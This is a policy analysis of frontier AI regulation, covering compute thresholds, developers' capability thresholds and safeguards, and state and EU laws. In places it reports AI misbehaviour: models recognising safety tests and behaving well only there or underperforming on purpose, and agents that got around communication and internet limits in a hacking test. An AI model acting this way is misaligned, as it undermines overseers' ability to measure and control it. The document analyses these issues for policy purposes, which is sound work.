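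Training after the main run once took about 1% of a model's compute. By mid-2025, observers put the share at 10 to 20%, and many expected it to grow. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on selected material), which makes the total more accurate. But a compute threshold still gives every operation equal weight, even though one spent on reinforcement learning may add more ability than one spent on the main run.

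Thinking time, the computation a model uses while answering, is harder to count, and a customer with a large budget can buy more of it to get better results from the same model. Hundreds of small models working together may also achieve what none of them could alone, and the July break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence of this. A law could add computation during use to the total, but the developer would not know the amount before release, and a harmless chatbot with many users would soon pass any threshold.

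Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher and 2 × 10^25 to train a student that gains much of the teacher's ability. If the law counts only the compute used to train the student, the student falls below the 10^26 threshold. The company is still a frontier developer in California because of the teacher, but the state's requirement to publish a report before releasing a frontier model might not apply to the student. Another company that trained the same student on the teacher's published answers might not be a frontier developer.

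Counting the teacher model's compute would close part of this gap. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports this, as does the Commission. The paper also recommends counting repeated computations and abandoned branches of a project, because developers could otherwise leave out large parts of their work to stay below a threshold. The compute definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list neither teacher models nor the computation used to generate training data.

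European law has a related rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that they take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule spares people who make small adjustments, but it also exempts anyone who removes the model's safeguards with a little extra training.

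The law would have to settle every such choice. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a training run that fails and restarts should count twice. They also ask what happens if a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design that its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. States could answer differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in another. Developers would have a reason to interpret the rules in whatever way kept them just under the threshold, and regulators would have to spend time checking their calculations.

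### Regulating the company

These difficulties help explain why Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large companies instead of models. Their sample "entity-based" trigger would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and would also consider a trigger based on spending on compute.

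They argue in part that companies change more slowly than models, so a law that targets companies should need fewer revisions. Legislators who cannot follow training methods can still understand a research budget. They compare drug regulation with bank regulation. Regulators can approve a drug itself because little that happens at the manufacturer after the drug ships can make it more dangerous. A failure in a bank's procedures, however, can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. They think an AI developer is more like the bank, since attackers can find new ways around a model's safeguards at any time after release.

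Some risks also depend little on a model's properties. A spy could steal an unpublished training method, an employee could sabotage the systems that keep models secure, or management could quietly abolish an internal safety committee. A law aimed at the developer can cover these risks. It also avoids arguments over when an updated model becomes a "new" one, because the company can report regularly on every model it is training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between.

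A developer could try to avoid the rule by splitting its research spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with similar tactics in banking and labor law, and there are so few frontier developers that such a split would be easy to spot. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count affiliates when they apply their financial thresholds.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies with modest budgets. If a developer could build a model capable of helping with a biological weapon for $50 million, a $1 billion threshold would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need their own supervision, and that society should invest in defenses against the risks from other developers. California's legislature recognized the same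 gap in SB 53, which declares that smaller companies' models may someday pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

Spending is also a proxy, and defining it raises some of the same problems as defining compute. A company would have to decide which salaries, chips and failed experiments count as spending on general-purpose AI research. The sample wording refers to models with reasoning abilities comparable to typical human cognition, so applying the rule would still require a judgment about capability. An entity-based rule works better for deciding whose conduct to supervise than for finding every dangerous model.

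### Compute as a first filter

The argument for keeping compute thresholds is that a first filter only has to select the models that deserve a closer look, with little effort and early enough to be useful, not prove that they are dangerous. SB 53 directs the department that reviews its definitions to favor tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is harder for outsiders to verify. The public does not know whether o1 crossed 10^26 operations, for example, though a regulator with access to company records could check. A capability test does poorly on all three criteria until the model exists and someone has examined it.

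Even Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that nobody has devised a better trigger based on the properties of models. They describe a possible intermediate step, in which a law uses compute to identify a company and then regulates the company's conduct as a whole. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly work this way. They cover a developer if it has a model above 10^26 operations, and the developer's finances then determine how many duties it has. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are cumulative, so a company that moves up a tier keeps all its earlier duties (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

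The right compute threshold depends on what the rules require of developers above it. If they only have to run basic tests and report the results, covering some harmless models burdens their developers little, and a threshold of 10^25 operations or lower is easy to defend. If they have to undergo months of outside review, the same threshold could stop a start-up from competing. A low compute threshold for basic testing, with heavier duties for large spenders and for any model that tests show to be dangerous, would handle the three invented developers better than any single criterion. An official would also need the power to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and to apply the rules to a dangerous model that falls below it.

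## How is a model judged to be more dangerous, and what must its developer then do?

Regulators use training compute to choose which models to examine, but somebody still has to decide how dangerous each one is. To do this, developers describe how a disaster could happen (the threat model), name the ability a model would need to contribute to it (the capability threshold), test for that ability, and judge from the results whether the model has it. If it does, they add safeguards and assess the risk that remains. Most disputes are about whether the model has the ability, because the test results rarely settle that.

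### One threshold from start to finish

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains a table with four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research. Beside each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps all four thresholds and leaves the known-weapons entry unchanged. Neither table has a threshold for cyberattacks, so neither required Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview over its hacking ability.

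Anthropic's threat model for known weapons is a person or small team with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a weapon but lacks the know-how. They could get help from the ordinary product by getting around its safeguards (a jailbreak), or they could steal the model's weights. A model crosses the threshold if it could "significantly help" such people make or obtain a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic puts no number on "significantly" or "catastrophic". It uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, whereas SB 53 sets specific figures.

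Next, testers use quick tests to measure the model's knowledge of biology. They have to draw out its best performance, since a determined attacker would do the same. They can have the model reason step by step, or give it several attempts and keep the best. A model that solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. In its 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques of this kind.

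In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began requiring its staff to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold. By early 2026 they could no longer make that argument convincingly for biology. Company experts draft the assessment under the current policy, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying it, make the final decision.

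For a model over the known-weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections it calls ASL-3, which it first switched on in May 2025. These rely heavily on classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers for weapons content. Anthropic also vets users who need exemptions, pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, and guards the weights against theft. To test these defenses, it built an automated system to search for jailbreaks, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. By Anthropic's own assessment, the system met its goal of at least matching the combined findings of the outsiders who attacked its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026.

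Some risk remains because no safeguard stops everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a thousand would-be attackers would succeed without AI and one in a hundred with an unrestricted model. If safeguards keep 95% of them from getting the model's help, the average success rate is 1.45 in a thousand, or 45% higher than without AI. Keeping the increase below 10% would require stopping about 99% of them. A model's danger therefore depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities, as Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic doesn't set an acceptable percentage, but every three to six months it publishes a risk report assessing the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it.

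### How the demand rises for new weapons

The threshold for new weapons assumes a much stronger attacker, and a model has to contribute much more to cross it.

| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | People with a basic technical background | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
| The model's contribution | Significant help | Work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
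| Anthropic's own plan | At least ASL-3 protections | At least ASL-3 protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting and answering the threat |
| Recommended resistance to jailbreaks | Individuals and small teams cannot easily and reliably get around the safeguards | Even a well-funded, well-staffed team is unlikely to do so reliably |
| Recommended security | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Roughly level four on RAND's five-level scale, depending on the strongest plausible attacker |

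RAND, a research organization, described the top level of its scale as "currently not possible" to reach, so Anthropic's recommendation stops one level below it. Most of the increase between the two thresholds is in what Anthropic recommends for the industry. Anthropic's own commitment is at least ASL-3 at both, as the research organization GovAI also notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If a legislature copied only Anthropic's commitments, developers would have few extra duties at the second threshold.

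Anthropic reworded the new-weapons threshold in May 2026. The earlier text covered models that could significantly help attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new text, the model must be able to substitute for a scarce specialist, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, notes that Anthropic called it a clarification and not a substantive revision. That is hard to accept for every case, because a model that greatly sped up an expert team without replacing its leading specialist might cross the old threshold but not the new one.

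When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it placed the model above the threshold for known weapons but below the one for new weapons, because it judged that the model could not replace a leading specialist. The model therefore needs ASL-3 protections, but Anthropic's own standard does not yet require safeguards that would withstand a well-funded team.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

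OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels in its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. The April 2025 version defined them as follows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | The model could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm |
| Biology and chemistry | It helps people with basic technical training create a known threat | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human involvement |
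| Cybersecurity | It automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal |
| When safeguards must be ready | Before release | During development as well |

OpenAI's High level for biology is close to Anthropic's known-weapons threshold. Its Critical level differs more from Anthropic's next threshold, because a model can also reach it by doing the work without human involvement. In April 2025 OpenAI had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it committed to halting development of any such model until it had done so.

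In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported at the time. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organizations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities.

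The move from High to Critical took about seven months. Both times, OpenAI raised its precautions before it had proof of danger. Reaching Critical, the highest level, changed the conditions for releasing Astra but did not keep it off the market, and OpenAI itself decided when it had met those conditions.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed lists

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) have changed meaning twice. In 2023 a level described both a class of models and the safeguards they needed. From October 2024 it described only the safeguards, so that one dangerous ability no longer triggered every precaution. Since February 2026 Anthropic has used the levels only to describe the protections on its existing models, and it no longer defines ASL-4 or ASL-5 in advance.

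Under the older approach, a developer knew what it had to do. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or the required ASL-3 safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not install the safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. Under its non-binding 2024 plans for ASL-3, staff would need a colleague's approval and a hardware key to reach the weights, decoy copies of the weights would expose intruders, and specialists would sweep the premises for hidden listening devices.

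Anthropic stopped listing controls for future models partly because it doubted that any company could meet the strictest levels alone. It also found that listing controls before anybody had seen the models was "overly rigid", and that particular testing methods went out of date. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it said this would undermine the policy's purpose. Version 3.0 of the policy instead recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that people will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm with its model. It also drops Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause.

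Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an idea of what such an argument involves. Its case on sabotage rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that expected harm from their known faults is low, that severe unknown faults affecting all of a model's behavior are very unlikely, and that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. If the conclusion required all eight claims, and each had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 66%. But some of the claims are backups for others, so the case may be stronger than that. A regulator would have to work out which claims would have to be false for the whole argument to fail.

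A regulator that copied the list approach could enforce it with ordinary inspectors, who can check whether two people must approve access to the weights. Every developer would face the same requirements. The list also exposes minor failures. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin its policy required. Nobody could have identified either failure if the policy had asked only for a good argument. However, a company can satisfy every item and still have a dangerous model, because the list reflects what its writers knew at the time.

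A rule that requires a strong argument for safety deals better with new dangers and puts the burden on the developer, which must explain why its model is safe even against threats that no official thought of. But Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good assessment "may be very different from another's", and it thinks outside bodies should decide which arguments are adequate. Such a body would need access to confidential evidence and enough expertise to find flaws in a long technical case written by people paid to make it persuasive. Without one, the developer would decide whether its own argument was strong enough.

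A combination seems better than either form alone. The law could specify the precautions that hardly anyone disputes, such as controlled access to weights and detailed logs, and require an argument for the rest. Lists are also more flexible when their author can edit them. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users with a jailbreak, and that few employees could steal a model. That reasoning is plausible, but if a law had set the standard, an official would have had to accept the reasoning before Anthropic could make the change.

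### What the biology trial measured

A knowledge test doesn't measure most of what makes a weapon hard to build, including practice with cells and equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the randomized laboratory trial that Anthropic supported. Anthropic called the results ambiguous. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet.

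In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five) of the others. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced the novices' chances by about a quarter, more than doubled them, or had an effect somewhere in between.

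So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial could not have ruled out a large effect on completion. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled a 6.6% completion rate, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the effect about seven times in ten. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. But a regulator setting a threshold for catastrophic risk also cares about the few who succeed, and about models released after the trial ended.

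A larger trial would give statistically stronger results, but they would be even further out of date. One practical answer is to run smaller trials continuously and use them to check which quick tests predict success in the laboratory.

### Models that recognize a test

Safety tests also assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. Models can often tell the two apart. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. The models tested are now well over a year old.

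A model that recognizes a test can distort the results if it behaves differently because of it. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 1% of real tasks, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see dangerous behavior in 0.1% of tests, a tenth of the real rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, and testers would then place it below a capability threshold it should have crossed.

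In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. It relies partly on monitoring how the models behave in internal use, where there is no artificial test to notice. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the sabotage assessment. Such a review can catch mistakes, but Claude belongs to the family of systems being assessed. For more advanced models, Anthropic's policy recommends "very high evidentiary standards", because AI systems may by then produce much of the evidence about their own safety and be able to manipulate it.

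### When declaring a threshold is costly

Even with good evidence, a developer has an incentive to conclude that its model falls just short of a threshold. Declaring that the model has crossed it may delay a product, require expensive security and alarm customers. The same company often defines the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets borderline results, so this incentive can sway its judgment even when nobody acts in bad faith.

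Anthropic's threshold for automated research leaves much room for interpretation. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but said that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It has since rewritten the threshold. Under version 3.4 of its policy, a developer reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A developer also reaches it by observing or expecting AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly due in large part to automation, with further acceleration likely. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so fitting two such years into one would give an 81-fold gain.

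Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on an unredacted version, found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures, which in Anthropic's example would mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a separate METR estimate of about double, with a range from 1.3 to 3. The measurement therefore could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward saying it had not.

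On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that the threshold had been met after all. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model alone did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the prospectus covers the company's whole research effort.

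The declaration is evidence that a company will sometimes report a crossing before it has to, but weaker evidence of what the same company would do if crossing meant stopping work. Anthropic's main duties at this threshold are to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of all critical development work, test its models' behavior systematically, and submit its risk reports to outside review. It had begun some of this work months earlier. The setting of the declaration may also have mattered, because American securities law can make a company liable for misleading investors about important risks. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

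An actual delay is a much heavier burden. In late November Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to meet higher safety standards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei called this substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that he said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). If every declared crossing brought a delay that long, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would be worth arguing about.

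A law could weaken this incentive by spreading duties over several smaller steps, so that less depends on any one judgment. An outside body could also make the decision, provided it sees the evidence. Anthropic redacted much of what METR had seen, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could help other developers speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An official with a right to see the unredacted report could judge whether a model had crossed the threshold without publishing those details.

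## Which binding rules already apply to frontier developers?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, all of which mainly require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. In early December 2026, only California's was fully in force. No American state official can yet overrule a developer's judgment that its model falls below a danger threshold. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers or have a model taken off the market.

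### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). In an analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047.

Some duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. When it releases a new model, it must publish a short transparency report giving the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

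A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. Its transparency reports must summarize its risk assessments and outsiders' role in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

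SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, according to the text that AGORA reproduces. The hypothetical research laboratory discussed earlier, with a very large model and $10 million in revenue, would have to publish a transparency report but would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so. A safety employee who suffered retaliation there could still sue.

Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Violations can add up, and a public lawsuit has other costs, but a company could easily afford to pay the fine if delaying a release would cost more.

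### What counts as an incident

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The only category that doesn't require harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

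The July break-in at Hugging Face would be hard to classify. Without deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fit the deception category. Its agents got around limits on communication and internet access. The exception for deception tests would probably not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking. But lawyers could dispute whether turning a shared server into a message board deceived OpenAI, and whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the July 19 alert counted as discovery, OpenAI would have had until August 3 to report.

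The public would not necessarily have seen the report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, aggregated information, starting January 1, 2027.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter proposal. As introduced, it would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but the legislature removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 still barred a developer from releasing a model it had determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended Act has no such ban. Like the Illinois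 law, it closely follows California's template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

New York adds some oversight by requiring large developers to file disclosure statements, renew them every two years and share the cost of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department can also write regulations, and MultiState notes that it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". This lets New York demand more information without another vote in the legislature. The power is useful, but it does not extend to setting a safety standard or stopping a release.

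Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law repeats much of SB 53 word for word, including the narrow definition of an incident, but gives developers less time to report. They must report within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they cannot wait for a full investigation.

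| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
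| Disclosure statement by large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year |

From January 2027, an Illinois provision bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a license requirement, but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and nothing about the model's safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

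### Annual audits in Illinois

The important addition in Illinois is an annual audit. A large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in the California or New York law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

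The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the law includes rules meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. It must also have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

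At the end of the audit, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

These audits test compliance with the law's publication and framework requirements. If a developer's framework requires a biology test before every release and the developer skips it for one model, the auditor should catch the omission. But if the framework requires only a weak test and the developer runs it every time, the auditor can report full compliance even though the model may be dangerous. The auditor may recommend improvements when it finds a departure from the rules, but the developer does not have to adopt them.

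State officials may see little more than the public does, because the law entitles the emergency management agency and the attorney general to the auditor's report "with redactions". An official who doubted the auditor's conclusion might be unable to check the evidence. Even so, an annual audit by someone who has read the unredacted documents is a stronger check than California or New York has, where the law relies on developers to describe their own compliance.

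### California's two laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which covers organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which covers the registration of auditors. Neither law requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

SB 813 directs a state agency to set, by January 1, 2028, the criteria for recognizing "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. Applicants must show relevant expertise and describe the tests and methods they would use. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an organization over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly states that no company has to hire one of these organizations to develop or deploy a model.

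An earlier draft would have set up a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In the final law, working groups only help to identify standards. A developer may still want an audit, because a court can consider it as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, if someone sues over harm from a model.

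In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation but describes its framework as voluntary. Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier. California's law may be the first to create a system for recognizing qualified assessors, which is a smaller step than requiring audits.

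AB 1405 regulates auditors. The state must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must meet independence standards and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

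The Illinois audits begin on the same day that California's criteria for assessors are due, and a year before California's registry has to open. Illinois developers will therefore have to find qualified auditors before either the criteria or the registry has a track record.

### What a developer may change without breaking the law

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each required subject. The law does not specify how capable a model must be to cross a threshold, which safeguards must follow or when development must stop. A developer may therefore raise a threshold, test less often, replace a list of safeguards with a general promise or delete a commitment to pause. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and SB 53 sets no standard for an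 adequate justification. Illinois will have the same rule.

A developer that releases a model without a test its framework requires has broken the law and can be fined, but the same release can be legal if the developer first removes the test from the framework. Because developers have 30 days to publish a change, one may be able to change its framework on March 1, release a model under the new terms on March 2 and publish the change on March 31. The model's transparency report must summarize the steps taken under the framework, so readers might notice the change sooner, but only if they knew what to look for.

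This is still an improvement on voluntary commitments. A company now risks a fine for breaking a published promise without first changing it, or for misleading the public about its compliance. Employees who report a violation have legal protection. SB 53's preamble also justifies compulsory publication on the grounds that some developers had been reporting too little or inconsistently.

But making companies liable for their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A cautious lawyer will prefer a promise to test "as appropriate" over a promise to test every three months, because a regulator will struggle to prove that the company broke the vaguer one. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and the timing does not show that the law influenced the decision. If the commitment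 had been part of its framework under SB 53, Anthropic could have legally removed it by publishing the new text and a reason for the change.

### The European Union's two levels

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers of models on the market before then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The lower level of duties, in Article 53, requires a developer to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on its model the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

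The upper level covers models with systemic risk, which is broader than catastrophic risk in the American state laws. Systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, public security and fundamental rights that can spread widely, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking their safeguards. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against theft and tampering.

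These duties are brief and general. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets them out in more detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

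Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework and always examines four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also looks for other systemic risks. For each risk, it tests the model, estimates the danger and compares the result with criteria it set in advance, leaving a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced that risk. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. It gives the results to the Commission in a model report.

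The Code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Unlike California's definition, the five-day rule covers stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt.

European developers and their American competitors still write their own frameworks and choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. A signatory to the EU's code of practice must send the Commission an unredacted copy of any updated framework within five business days. The Commission can then decide that the framework no longer satisfies Article 55 of the AI Act, even if the developer follows it. In California, by contrast, a company with a weak framework complies with that part of the law if it follows the framework and describes it honestly.

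### The Commission's powers and the Omnibus

For the first year, the Commission had no power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to fix a violation or reduce a systemic risk. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

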